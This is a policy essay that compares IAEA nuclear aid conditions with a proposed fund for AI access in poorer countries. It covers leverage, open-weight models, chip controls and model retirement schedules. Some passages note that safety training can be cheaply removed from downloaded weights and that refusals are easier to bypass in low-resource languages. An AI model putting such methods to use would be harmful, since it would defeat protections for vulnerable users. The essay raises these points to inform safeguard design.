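So far, governments have mostly used their power over AI companies to restrict what they do. An export control can stop a company from serving Kenya but can't require it to. No government is known to have ordered an AI company to supply a poorer country. Nuclear export law doesn't force Westinghouse to sell either, but nuclear states had their own uranium, laboratories and often manufacturers, so they could help other countries without ordering a company to do it.

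Companies also resist governments, sometimes successfully. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, one court permanently blocked a key designation, while an appeals court upheld another. A fund that had reached an understanding with Washington would still need one with the company.

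Nuclear supply was also less secure than the comparison suggests. In 1963 the United States agreed to fuel India's Tarapur power station for thirty years. In 1978 Congress barred such exports to countries that did not accept inspection of all their nuclear plants, and India refused the inspections. The dispute lasted four years, during which some American fuel still arrived and the reactors kept running, and France took over as supplier in 1982.

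In this respect Tarapur and Fable 5 differ in degree. In both cases a supplier state changed its terms after the customer had come to rely on the supply. But India already had the reactors on its soil with fuel in them, so the change in US policy started a negotiation. Anthropic's customers had only access to a hosted model, and they lost it within hours.

AI customers can find another supplier much faster than India could. On the evening of 12 June, a developer could move from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 or to a rival company's model. The switch would be only a nuisance for a chatbot that answers questions about bus times. But if a clinic had spent months checking Fable's answers in the local language, those checks would not cover the replacement. The clinic would have to choose between an untested substitute and no service, and an adequate safety condition would rule out the substitute until somebody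 had tested it.

Private ownership alone weakens the precedent only moderately. The Fund has to be a customer where the Agency could be a broker, and it needs a company's consent as well as a government's. Hosted access weakens the precedent more, because the supplier keeps the model after the sale. That would still be true if the United States nationalised Anthropic.

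## Can a safety condition hold when the technology can be copied?

A donor that pays for a recipient's access to a model could enforce a safety rule by ending payment when the recipient breaks it, cutting the recipient off as foreign customers were cut off in June. Nobody can cut off a country that has downloaded the model, or use that threat to make it test the model or report accidents. Whatever makes the supply more secure for the recipient also makes the conditions attached to it harder to enforce. Nuclear assistance had a milder form of this conflict, because the recipient kept the machine but had to replace some of what it ran on.

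### Why a recipient keeps its promise

A condition needs force twice, once when the recipient signs and again after the goods arrive.

A government deciding whether to accept assistance compares the offer with its best alternative. Let *B* be the value of the assistance, *A* the value of the alternative and *c* the burden of meeting the condition. The government gains from accepting only if *B* − *A* is greater than *c*. A country with no radiotherapy and no other donor will accept a demanding condition, because *A* is close to zero. If a free substitute is nearly as good as the assistance, *B* − *A* is small and the government will accept only a light condition.

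After delivery, the recipient already has *B*. It weighs the burden of further compliance against *p* × *F*, where *p* is the chance that the supplier notices a breach and acts on it, and *F* is the value of the supplies still to come. If no more supplies are to come, *F* is zero, and whether the recipient keeps its promise depends on its own interest, its laws and its concern for its reputation.

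Sometimes *c* is negative, as with the calibrated beam that a hospital wants anyway, and the condition needs no leverage. Leverage matters for requirements a recipient would skip if it could, such as a regulator with the power to close the treatment room, or a slow test before launching a service that a minister has already announced.

### The cobalt source

A cobalt-60 radiotherapy unit holds a small capsule of radioactive cobalt in a heavily shielded head. Only a few countries make the cobalt, because it has to spend a long time in a nuclear reactor. Each capsule has a serial number and a certificate of its activity, and the exporter, the hospital and the regulator can all keep a record of it. Over a hundred states have said they will follow a voluntary code under which the exporting side checks that the importing country has authorised the buyer. A hospital that dislikes one supplier's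 terms will probably find similar terms at another.

The capsule's cobalt-60 also decays at a rate that nobody can change. Its half-life is about 5.3 years, so the beam weakens by about 1 per cent a month, and a treatment that takes two minutes with a new source takes four minutes after 5.3 years. The hospital will therefore need a new source. When it asks for one, the regulator and the supplier can check again that the licence is current, that a physicist still works there and that the old capsule has somewhere safe to go. In the terms used above, *F* is a new source every five to seven years, and *p* is fairly high because the source is easy to count.

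This leverage ends when the hospital no longer wants a source. In 2000, scrap collectors in Samut Prakan, Thailand, took apart the head of a disused cobalt unit that its owner had moved to a car park without permission, and three people died of radiation exposure. Threatening to withhold another source would have had no effect on the owner, who had no use for one.

Many hospitals now use linear accelerators instead, which make their beam electrically and contain no radioactive source. The manufacturer still has some hold over these hospitals, because the machines need spare parts and engineers who know how to fit them. A condition can therefore hold without a controlled material, but only if the recipient will have to come back for something it cannot easily get from anyone else.

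### Waiting a few months for a free copy

Suppose a donor offers a health ministry hosted access to a frontier model, on condition that a local laboratory tests each new version before clinics use it. If the ministry thinks this is too slow, it can turn the offer down and wait for an open-weight model of about the same ability. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, which are the numbers set during training, so anyone with suitable computers can copy, run and alter the model.

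Open-weight models soon catch up with the best models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that this takes about four months for general capability, measured on an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, which test skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws. If that range held for Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, an open-weight model with the same cyber skills would have been due between August and November.

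Both figures need caution because developers can train a model to do well on known benchmarks, so an open-weight model may match another model's score before it is as useful. Neither figure measures performance in Setswana. The largest open-weight models also need a server full of specialised chips, so a ministry that can afford only an ordinary computer has to use a smaller model that is further behind. The supply of open-weight models depends on a fairly small number of companies that choose to publish them. If those companies stopped, existing copies would remain but no new models would be released.

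Even so, for most of what a poor country wants from AI, *A* is now close to *B*. A ministry that relies on open-weight models stays a few months behind the frontier, which hardly matters for a service that summarises crop reports. The delay might matter a good deal to a national cybersecurity team, because the team has to find the flaws in its own systems before attackers with newer tools do. A donor with access to a restricted model can offer that team something it could not download for at least half a year.

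Price gives funders less leverage than it used to. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Subsidizing something so cheap gives a funder very little power to make recipients comply with safety conditions, though newer and better models cost more.

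Publishing a model's weights also makes it hard to enforce a condition such as "keep the model's safety training in place." Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who holds the weights can remove that training with a small amount of further training. Gomes reports that this is quick and cheap, and that Britain's AI Security Institute found the current methods of preventing it insufficient. Gomes adds that researchers have done the same to a closed model whose developer let customers train it further. But a developer that hosts the model can at least monitor what its customers are doing and close their accounts.

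A health ministry is much more likely to put a model into clinics without checking whether its advice is good than to strip out its safety training, which it has little reason to do. Open weights also make unchecked deployment easier, because the ministry can download the model and use it with patients without involving a supplier.

### Does software defeat the nuclear model?

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the London think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) give the physical basis for the objection that AI has nothing like uranium. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium, highly enriched uranium or similar materials, and inspectors can detect even tiny traces of them. AI is mostly software and has countless uses, so Afina and Lewis think it is difficult or impossible to contain, particularly as more of it becomes open source.

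AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel that lets some countries have material for power stations and keeps it from others that want bombs. A cartel works only if its members control a good that nobody can get without them (an "excludable" good), and the article finds no such input to AI. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them, Chinese companies may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.

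The article somewhat overstates the contrast with AI when it says that nuclear technology depends on finite raw materials found in few places. Uranium ore is fairly common, but few countries can enrich it, because enrichment takes thousands of precise centrifuges and years of practice. What is scarce is therefore an industrial process, and AI also depends on a scarce industrial process.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses that process to argue the opposite. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of the newest chips, in data centres that are expensive, easy to spot and use a lot of power. He thought a single training run might need 5 gigawatts by 2030, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. He also notes that each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the group of states that coordinates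 nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making advanced chips have between one and three, all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea.

Belfield therefore proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which member states would export large quantities of the newest AI chips only to countries that an international agency had found to be following its safety rules. He thinks members would keep their leverage, because chips improve so quickly that a company cannot stay at the frontier with a stockpile of old ones. He acknowledges that the scheme would reward smuggling, and that countries without access might call it as unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would also become much less useful if more computing power stopped producing better models, or if developers learned to train with far fewer chips or to spread the work over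 many small sites.

Some of that happened soon after he wrote. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, working under American export controls, published R1, an open-weight model that it claimed could rival the leading systems at a fraction of the cost. R1 showed that the barrier was lower than many people had assumed, although DeepSeek still needed thousands of advanced chips.

The figures on who has the chips support Belfield. According to Epoch data that Gomes reports, the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's computing performance in large AI clusters and China has about 15 per cent. The data are from 2025 and cover only part of the world's clusters, so the exact shares may be off. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) gave an older, lower estimate of more than two-thirds of the supply for the two countries together. Gomes also cites a count of cloud regions,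 the places where cloud companies rent out computers. Only 30 countries had a region that offered AI chips. China and the United States had 49 such regions between them, and the rest of the world had 52.

These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns making a model and the other concerns copying it. Klyman and Piliero accept both. They think governments can restrict who builds the most advanced models, since that takes a physical input that few countries produce, but that very little can stop a model's spread once its developer has released it openly. Making and copying are the same thing for cobalt, because every capsule has to go through a reactor, whereas only the first copy of an AI model needs a large data centre.

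### What a fund could withhold

Belfield's reply would help an agency find out who was training dangerous models, but it would help an aid fund much less, because the fund's recipients do not train frontier models. Guterres's plan would give them a small amount of local computing power, and Belfield would mostly not control amounts that small. He and his co-authors estimated that the chips worth controlling made up about one in 400,000 chips. An agreement of that kind could stop a Gulf state from building a giant data centre without safety rules, but a poor country could still use a triage chatbot without testing it.

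Even without an export cartel, a fund has leverage as long as the recipient still wants what the fund pays for, because the fund can withhold it. The table compares a cobalt source with what an AI fund might supply.

| What the recipient gets | Can the supplier keep track of it? | Does the recipient have to come back for more? | Can it get the same thing elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt-60 source | Yes | Yes, every five to seven years | Yes, but mostly on similar terms |
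| AI chips | Yes, by serial number and visits | Only for repairs or newer chips | Yes, at full price and subject to export controls |
| Hosted access to a restricted frontier model | Yes, the host can log every request | Yes, all the time | Not until other models catch up |
| Hosted access to an open-weight model | Yes, the host can log every request | Yes, all the time | Yes, from other hosts or by downloading it |
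| Downloaded weights | No | Only for a newer model | Yes, free of charge |

Chips are the nearest thing AI has to a controlled material. Like cobalt sources, they are expensive physical objects that their owners may want to replace after about five years. A cobalt source loses half its strength in that time, but an old chip still runs about as fast as it did when new and is slow only compared with its successors. Falling behind newer chips matters to a company competing at the frontier, which is why Belfield can say that chips are hard to stockpile. A hospital with a diagnostic model that works can keep using its old server until it breaks.

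Chips are also easier to divert. Gomes notes that in December 2025 the US Department of Justice broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. A stray cobalt source can set off a radiation alarm at a port, but a crate of chips looks like any other crate of electronics. A fund that placed valuable chips in many countries would have to send someone to count them periodically, mostly to guard against resale, a familiar problem for aid agencies.

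A fund has the most control when it pays for hosted access. In the example of the health ministry, the Fund could first pay for a small amount of access that only the test laboratory could use. Once the laboratory had tested the model in the clinics' languages and published the results, the Fund would pay for enough access to serve patients. As in the radiotherapy project, the most valuable part would come last, because nobody wants to cut off a service that patients depend on.

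But this hold belongs first to the company and its government, as the events of June showed, and the Fund has it only through them. It might be better to attach the condition to the shared regional pools of chips that participants proposed at Bridgetown. A pool owned by several governments could run open-weight models for its members, keep logs, and give full access only to services that had passed a local test. No foreign company could switch off the models, and the members would write the rules. A member could still leave and run a smaller model on its own machine, so the pool would have to be good enough for members to prefer it.

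Gomes makes a related argument about restrictions in general. He expects that if governments restrict access without offering an alternative, people will turn to smuggled chips, unsupervised local copies and unaudited suppliers. A subsidised, monitored cloud service would, he argues, keep more of the activity where someone can check it. His evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Smuggling and the growth of local AI tools are real, but local tools would probably have spread even without restrictions because they are cheap and private. His reasoning still applies to a fund whose conditions are too strict, since a ministry may refuse the donor's slow test and use a downloaded model without testing it.

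Gomes would go further and build some control into the chips, so that an outsider could verify what kind of work they were doing. That could in principle restore a supplier's hold over downloaded models. He acknowledges difficulties with existing chips, large-scale use and civil liberties. For an aid programme, the measure seems out of proportion. A foreign monitor inside donated servers would be far more intrusive than a radiation safety rule, and the recipient government could buy ordinary servers for the price of a few vehicles.

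Once a recipient has downloaded a model's weights, the Fund can attach conditions only to other things, such as the engineers' salaries, the server or the next grant. If the recipient needs none of these, the safety rule holds only if the recipient agrees with it. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, makes agreement the central problem for nuclear-style regulation. He argues that states accepted nuclear controls because they shared a view of the threat, and he saw no such consensus on how AI could cause a catastrophe. He was writing about inspection and artificial general intelligence, but agreement is at least as important for aid. A health ministry needs to believe only that an untested chatbot could give a mother the wrong dose for her child, which is much easier to show than that AI could destroy the world.

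### Did the nuclear conditions prevent weapons programmes?

So far, this comparison has relied on how the nuclear conditions should work. Research on how they worked in practice is mostly about weapons. It tests whether recipients of technical cooperation kept the promise of peaceful use that they all make, rather than whether they followed safety standards.

The most direct study is Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). Earlier researchers had looked at nuclear help that one state gives another. *Spreading Temptation* (2009), for example, used data on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements and found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced security threats. Brown and Kaplow noticed that nobody had examined the Agency's own programme, although it was the most widely available source of help.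 They assembled data on its technical cooperation projects since 1972 to test whether recipient states were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They reasoned that some projects make a weapons programme cheaper, for instance by training people who could later work on one.

The study found that states were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if they had received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel. The effect was statistically significant and large enough to matter. A radiotherapy project is a different kind of assistance, so the finding is not evidence that helping hospitals spreads nuclear weapons.

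The direction of cause and effect is harder to establish. A government that already wants a weapon has a good reason to ask for fuel-cycle projects, and a statistical model can only partly correct for hidden ambitions. Perhaps only a dozen states have sought nuclear weapons since 1972, so a few cases can change the result. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested the explanations that quantitative researchers had offered and found that few explained existing patterns well and even fewer helped predict which states would seek weapons. He concludes that findings in this field are more tentative than scholars usually think.

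Other scholars doubt that civil nuclear help is dangerous on balance. Hymans (2011), who studied Tito's Yugoslavia, argues that it may often hold back a developing country's capacity to build weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* accepts that energy programmes could in principle lead to weapons but finds that they seldom do, largely because people who feared that outcome acted to prevent it. If that is right, controls made a difference, but they went well beyond the Agency's conditions and included, for example, pressure from the United States.

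None of this research can isolate the effect of the peaceful-use promise. Every technical cooperation project carried the promise, so Brown and Kaplow had no projects without it for comparison. Fuel-cycle help might have done more damage without the promise, but their result suggests that the promise was not enough to cancel out the effect of the help.

### What American auditors found

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined how the programme was run. The United States was paying about a quarter of the programme's budget, and a Senate subcommittee wanted to know whether that money was helping anyone build weapons. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009) covers 1997 to 2007 and draws on financial records and interviews in Washington and Vienna.

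The auditors found that American officials had little information about the projects they were supposed to screen. The Energy Department and its laboratories reviewed 1,565 proposed projects between 1998 and 2006, but had only the title for 1,519 of them, or 97 per cent. They still flagged 43 projects as carrying some risk of contributing to weapons, and the Agency approved 34 of those. The State Department could document its response to the laboratories' concerns in only one case.

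GAO also found that the Agency did not require countries to accept full inspection in order to receive help. In 2007, 17 states and territories without a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force together received about $6.7 million. Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism, received more than $55 million over the eleven years. The Agency's Board found in September 2005 that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations, but Iran's technical cooperation projects were not restricted until February 2007, after a UN Security Council resolution.

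The Agency's officials did not regard this as a failure. The head of technical cooperation told the auditors that "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries" in the programme, and that including as many states as possible mattered more than excluding some for political reasons. Other officials said that the Statute did not let staff refuse a member state help on such grounds, even after the Board had found a breach. They had a point, since the ban on political conditions is part of why poorer states trust the programme. But the Agency did turn down a project when enough members saw a danger in it. In 2006 it refused Iran's request for help with a heavy-water reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium.

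The State Department also defended the programme, telling the auditors that no project in the four listed countries had been shown to have contributed to weapons of mass destruction and that the Agency had adequate checks. GAO replied that the department could hardly be sure of this with so little information. The auditors could not judge the checks either, because the Agency had restricted their access to its internal reviews. The 97 per cent figure therefore largely reflects what the United States could see, and the Agency's own reviewers may have seen more. GAO told a House committee in 2011 that the vast majority of projects had not involved sensitive material or technology.

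The Iranian case is the most useful part of the review for an AI fund. The Agency had leverage over Iran because it had projects under way there and more to come, but for seventeen months it did not use that leverage. *F* was substantial but *p* was low, because the people who ran the programme thought they had a duty to keep every member in. An AI fund that measures its success by the number of countries it serves will have the same reluctance. It could reduce the problem by deciding in advance, for all recipients alike, which payment will stop if a given test is missing, so that no official has to single out a country.

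A fund could avoid the other failure more easily by letting its donors and testers read whole proposals instead of titles. But they would find some AI projects harder to classify than nuclear ones. A specialist can tell fuel-cycle work from a plan to control tsetse flies. Klyman and Piliero point out that no comparable line separates peaceful from harmful AI, since the same system can help a chemist find a drug or a terrorist make a poison. Similarly, a national team that learns to find flaws in its own networks can use the same skills on neighbouring countries' networks.

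There is much less evidence on the safety condition itself. GAO planned to assess how much technical cooperation improved the safety of nuclear installations and chose a sample of projects to examine, but it dropped the question because the Agency did not let it interview the officials in charge. The Agency had no good figures of its own, since its performance measures did not count results such as additional cancer patients treated or new regulations adopted. It also did not systematically check whether countries continued a project's work after the help ended.

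The written promise seems to have done little by itself. Recipients had agreed for decades to follow the Agency's standards, but by the mid-1990s the Agency judged that around fifty of its member states still lacked an adequate system for radiation protection. It responded with a large project to help them draft laws, set up regulators and list their radioactive sources.

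## Can a multi-year aid programme keep up with models that change within weeks?

The Agency could spend years helping those fifty states set up regulators because radiation did not change in the meantime. A physicist who learned to measure a cobalt beam in the 1990s would measure the same gamma rays from a new source today. But by the time a team receives the money it requested to test an AI model, the developer may no longer offer that model.

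### The Agency's calendar

Preparing one of the IAEA's two-year programme cycles takes almost as long as carrying it out. The IAEA asked governments for proposals for the 2026–2027 programme in January 2024. Governments had until 31 May 2024 to submit project concepts and until 17 May 2025 to finish the designs, with several rounds of comments from Agency staff in between. The Board was due to approve the programme in November 2025, 22 months after the call. For the 2028–2029 programme, a note of 16 February 2026 gave governments until 31 May to propose projects. A ministry that thought of a project in June 2026 would normally have to wait for the cycle that starts in 2030.

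Many commitments last longer than one programme cycle. Pakistan's latest country programme framework with the IAEA runs from 2026 to 2031, as Dawn reported. An IAEA project that helps countries prepare for nuclear power follows three earlier ones of four years each. A cobalt unit can treat patients for twenty years or more if the hospital keeps replacing the source.

The safety standards change even more slowly. The Agency's main requirements for radiation protection, the Basic Safety Standards, date from 2014 and replaced a version from 1996. The 2014 revision lowered the annual limit for the lens of a worker's eye from 150 to 20 millisieverts (averaged over five years), because researchers had found cataracts at lower doses than they expected. The whole-body limit did not change. The revision reflected eighteen years of new research on radiation, which itself had stayed the same.

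Slow planning does little harm when the technology is a cobalt unit, since 22 months is less than a tenth of its working life. The Agency also avoids surprises by considering only projects that use "well-developed, mature" techniques. It can move faster when it has to, as in 2020, when it sent equipment for detecting the Covid-19 virus to more than 120 countries without waiting for the next cycle.

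### Fifteen leaders in one cycle

AI development has no fixed schedule, but Epoch AI tracks the top model on its Capabilities Index, which draws on more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks.

Epoch counted 17 models taking the lead over 28 months, or about one every seven weeks. At that rate, about 15 models would take the lead during a two-year programme cycle. The Agency required governments to submit concepts by 31 May 2024 for work that may continue until December 2027, 43 months later. About 26 models would take the lead in that time at the same rate.

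METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, instead measures the length of task that a system can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated in 2026 that this length doubles about every four months. If that continued, it would double six times during a two-year grant, so a system that could do one-hour tasks at the start would be followed by one that could do 64-hour tasks at the end.

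This calculation depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's longer record, from 2019 to 2025, shows a doubling about every seven months, which would mean only an elevenfold increase in two years. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can yet confirm a figure like 64 hours.

Neither sum measures how often a health ministry has to change anything. Epoch counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader. GPT-5 lost the lead after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, from the same company, which scored 150.5 against 150.0. The uncertainty range around each score is at least nine points wide. Epoch acknowledges that several models would have led for somewhat longer if it had counted only statistically significant changes. New models have also been taking the lead sooner and by smaller margins, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted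 a year*.

Small improvements add up. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scored eleven points higher than GPT-5 had less than nine months earlier. But an old model does not get worse when a new one overtakes it, so a clinic that was happy with GPT-5 had no reason to become unhappy with it when a newer model came out.

### Models with a closing date

A clinic has to act when the company that hosts its model withdraws it. OpenAI has set 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the original version of GPT-5, 16 months after its release. That lifespan is shorter than the 22 months between the Agency's call for proposals and the Board's approval. If an AI fund copied the Agency's timetable and let applicants name a model, it could approve money for a model that had already been shut down.

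A ministry that met the Agency's deadline of 31 May 2024 with a project built on OpenAI's newest model would have used GPT-4o, released that month. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for that version, ten months into a two-year project. OpenAI plans to shut down two later versions in January 2027, so switching to one of them would have gained the ministry less than three months.

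OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models and three months' notice for specialised variants. It may retire preview models with about two weeks' notice, and any model sooner for safety or legal reasons. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its retirement date. Six months is enough for a laboratory to test a replacement if it already has the staff, test questions and money, but far too short if it must first apply for a new grant.

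The recommended replacement may also change while the laboratory is testing it. In August 2026 OpenAI recommended that GPT-5 customers move to GPT-5.6 Sol, but by mid-November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. A laboratory that had spent the autumn testing GPT-5.6 Sol would have to either start again with GPT-6.1 Sol or deploy a model that OpenAI would probably retire sooner.

Work built on a model can be lost when the model is withdrawn. If a ministry pays to fine-tune a hosted OpenAI model (train it further on the ministry's own examples), OpenAI closes the fine-tuned version on the same day as the original. The ministry keeps its examples but will need another way to use them, because OpenAI's self-service fine-tuning stops taking new jobs from existing customers in January 2027. With six months' notice, OpenAI is also closing its hosted testing tool on 30 November 2026. A test laboratory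 that had stored its questions only there would have to move them before then.

Some hosted models have lasted much longer. OpenAI kept the June 2023 version of GPT-4 available for more than three years. But a ministry can't count on that, and would be sensible to assume that a hosted model will be withdrawn before a grant of two years or more ends.

### What the recipient still has afterwards

Just before the Bridgetown summit, the UN's scientific panel published a brief on how countries can build AI capacity. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) describes three routes: countries can use existing systems, run or adapt openly available models, or build their own. Every route requires suitable computing power, skills, working practices, institutions and data. The panel found that data and the rules for managing them have the highest reuse value and receive the least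 investment.

Data might remain useful after a model is replaced. If a ministry records nurses and patients talking about fever in Setswana, and doctors mark what the right advice would have been, the ministry can use this data to adapt one model this year and a different one in three years. It can also set part of the data aside to test every model it considers. The table compares such data with other things a grant might buy.

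| What the grant buys | What makes it lose value | What the recipient still has |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a named hosted model | The developer closes the model | Its own instructions, examples and test results |
| A licence or computing credits | The term ends | Staff who have used the product |
| AI chips | Newer chips do the same work for less | A usable server, until it breaks |
| A published test set | Developers train new models on the answers | People who can write new questions |
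| Trained staff | They leave, or learned only one product | Whatever they taught others and wrote down |
| Curated local data | Language, medicine and prices change | Most of the collection, if the rights allow reuse |
| Procurement rules | New kinds of product appear | A text that officials can amend |

Data keep their value only if later projects can reuse them. If patients agreed to the use of their recordings in one company's product, the ministry can't simply give the recordings to the next supplier. If every district labels its records differently, someone has to clean them up again for each project. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data recommends common technical standards so that institutions can link and reuse locally produced data, while each country keeps its own rules on access. This work is dull and has little public visibility, which may be part of the reason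 it gets so little money.

The panel's finding also probably applies more to some data than to others. If future models learned Setswana well from other sources, a collection made for adapting models would be less useful. The part held back for testing would still be useful, because the ministry could use it to check whether the new models had learned the language. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* likewise recommends test questions written with native speakers, so that countries can judge systems in their own languages.

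The ministry should keep some of those questions secret, because a model may have memorised published ones. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, plans to hold back a growing share of its test material to stop developers from gaming it. Hard tests also need replacing as models improve. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced 13 additional benchmarks in July, after nine the month before. A local laboratory has an easier job than Epoch, because it doesn't need questions that are too hard for the best model in the world. A question about a feverish child stays useful as long as some models answer it wrongly.

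A course on using one company's product loses its value when the ministry changes product. Training stays useful for longer if it teaches people to draw a fair sample of patients' questions, compare a model's answers with those of doctors and work out how far to trust the result, because those skills apply to many models. But trained people can leave, often for better-paid jobs abroad, as they do after nuclear training. Counting the people trained, which Guterres suggested as a milestone for some grants, would not show how many had left. The Fund would learn more by asking how many trainees still do the work two years later.

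An aid programme can buy computing power or rent it. A chip named in a proposal of May 2024 might not arrive until 2027, when the same money would buy a faster one. The proposal could avoid this by specifying the work the equipment must do and leaving the choice of chip until the order is placed. According to Xinhua, the panel thinks countries can adapt modest language models using open models, rented computing power and curated local data. Renting suits that kind of job, which may take a few weeks, but it suits a clinic's daily service less well because somebody would have to pay the bill every month.

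### A clinic that keeps the same model

A fund could avoid most of this trouble by not trying to keep up with frontier models. For example, a clinic could run an open-weight model on its own server and test it for one job, sorting patients by urgency. Nobody could withdraw that model. If it did the job well enough in 2026, it may still do so in 2030, no matter how many other models have led Epoch's index in between.

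The speed at which models change is a serious objection to the sums above, and people who know the recipients' needs raise it. eTrade for all reports that Lacina Koné, the head of Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital technology across the continent, has argued that hype about new models hides the actual value of AI systems. The panel's evidence is consistent with his view. According to UNIN, AI applications built for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. Few such tools need the newest general-purpose model.

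Rapid turnover even helps buyers who can wait. In Epoch's data, GPT-5.4 nano, a very small OpenAI model released in March 2026, scored slightly above Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model the previous August, though the difference is within the uncertainty of the scores. Developers usually charge far less for their small models, so a fund that waited a few months for one of comparable ability could often serve more clinics with the same money.

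So for a routine service, the rapid change in frontier models is a weak argument against multi-year aid. The clinic still has to keep testing its model, because the service around the model will change.

A nurse can read a bad suggestion from the model and ignore it. But if a contractor connects the model to the patient records and lets it book appointments, the same mistake could move a sick child's appointment to the following week without anyone noticing. A test that counted only wrong answers would miss this increase in potential harm, because the model's answers would be the same as before.

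The clinic might also open the service to patients at home, who would describe their symptoms in their own words, perhaps by voice, and sometimes in a dialect that the testers did not use. Even among the original users, nurses who checked every suggestion in the first month may stop checking once most suggestions have turned out to be right. The clinic then loses a safeguard that its first test depended on.

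Attackers' methods improve too, and someone may publish a new way round a model's refusals years after its release. The developer can't repair copies that other people have downloaded. An attacker can practise on another copy of the same model, where the clinic won't see the failed attempts. UNIN adds that safety protections are easier to get round in some languages with little training data than in English.

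Medicine also changes. If the country switches to a different first-line malaria drug, the model will keep recommending the old one until somebody gives it the new guideline. Somebody then has to test whether the model follows it and whether the change has broken anything else.

Hospitals already work this way with radiotherapy. A physicist measures the beam again after a repair or a change of source, and at regular intervals even if nothing seems to have changed. The physicist can also calculate in advance how much a cobalt beam will weaken. Nobody can make a similar prediction about when an AI service will go wrong, so a laboratory needs to retest it both on a regular schedule and after certain events listed in advance.

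### Budgets that allow for change

A fund could build these tests into its budget rules, and some of the rules already exist in the Agency's practice.

The simplest change is to pay for a function instead of a product. The grant agreement would describe a service, such as advice on fever in children, in Setswana and English, with a stated maximum rate of dangerous mistakes, in clinics where the internet fails for hours at a time. The ministry could then replace the model without asking for a new grant. Only testing could show that the replacement met the agreement's terms, so a grant written this way needs a laboratory from the start. Such a grant is also harder to audit, because an auditor can match a server to an invoice in minutes, but judging a service takes someone who understands it.

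The Fund could also wait to choose a model until a few months before the service opens. A hospital can't wait that long to choose a radiotherapy machine, because the builders need to know the type before they pour the concrete. Very little in an AI project depends on the exact model so early, provided the ministry keeps its data and instructions in a form other models can use.

Retesting needs a reserve that cannot be spent on anything else. A ministry that adopts a hosted model on its release and uses it for sixteen months has to replace it once in two years, or twice if it adopts the model late in its life, so the reserve does not have to cover 15 new models. Suppose, using invented figures, that the laboratory's first full test costs $60,000 and each repeat costs $25,000, because the questions and trained markers are already there. One forced replacement, one connection to the patient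 records and one extension to patients at home would require three repeats, costing $75,000. A grant that paid only for the first test would therefore cover less than half the cost of testing.

The laboratory must be able to draw on the reserve quickly. If it has six months to replace a model, it can't spend four of them waiting for a committee. The Fund could agree in advance on the events that release the money:

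- the developer announces that it will close the model;
- the ministry connects the service to new tools or data;
- the service opens to a new group of users or in another language;
- someone reports a serious mistake or a new method of attack.

Unspent money should carry over to the next year. Otherwise officials will spend it on something else every December, and the laboratory will have none left when it learns in January that a model it uses is being shut down.

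The Agency's practice of combining different time spans would help. A country plan may run for six years and a programme for two, but member states set the Technical Cooperation Fund's allocation one year at a time, as IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* shows for 2026. An AI fund could commit to salaries and data collection for several years while deciding on computing power annually. It would need more frequent reporting than the Agency's, though. According to IAEA's *WELCOME TO THE PREPARATION OF THE 2026-2027 TC PROGRAMME*, projects require annual progress reports and a self-evaluation at the end of the cycle, so a preview model could be released and withdrawn between two reports.

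Safety standards could work on two timescales as well. Kumari's *Why United Nations wants stronger global oversight as AI evolves rapidly* describes what the UN panel calls an "evidence dilemma", in which the technology may have moved on by the time regulators have enough evidence to act. A standard meant to last eighteen years could still require a ministry to test a service in its users' language and to test it again after a significant change. Advice on which tests to use would have to come out far more often. The United Nations has planned for this in the panel's work, with short briefs on particular topics as well as regular assessments.

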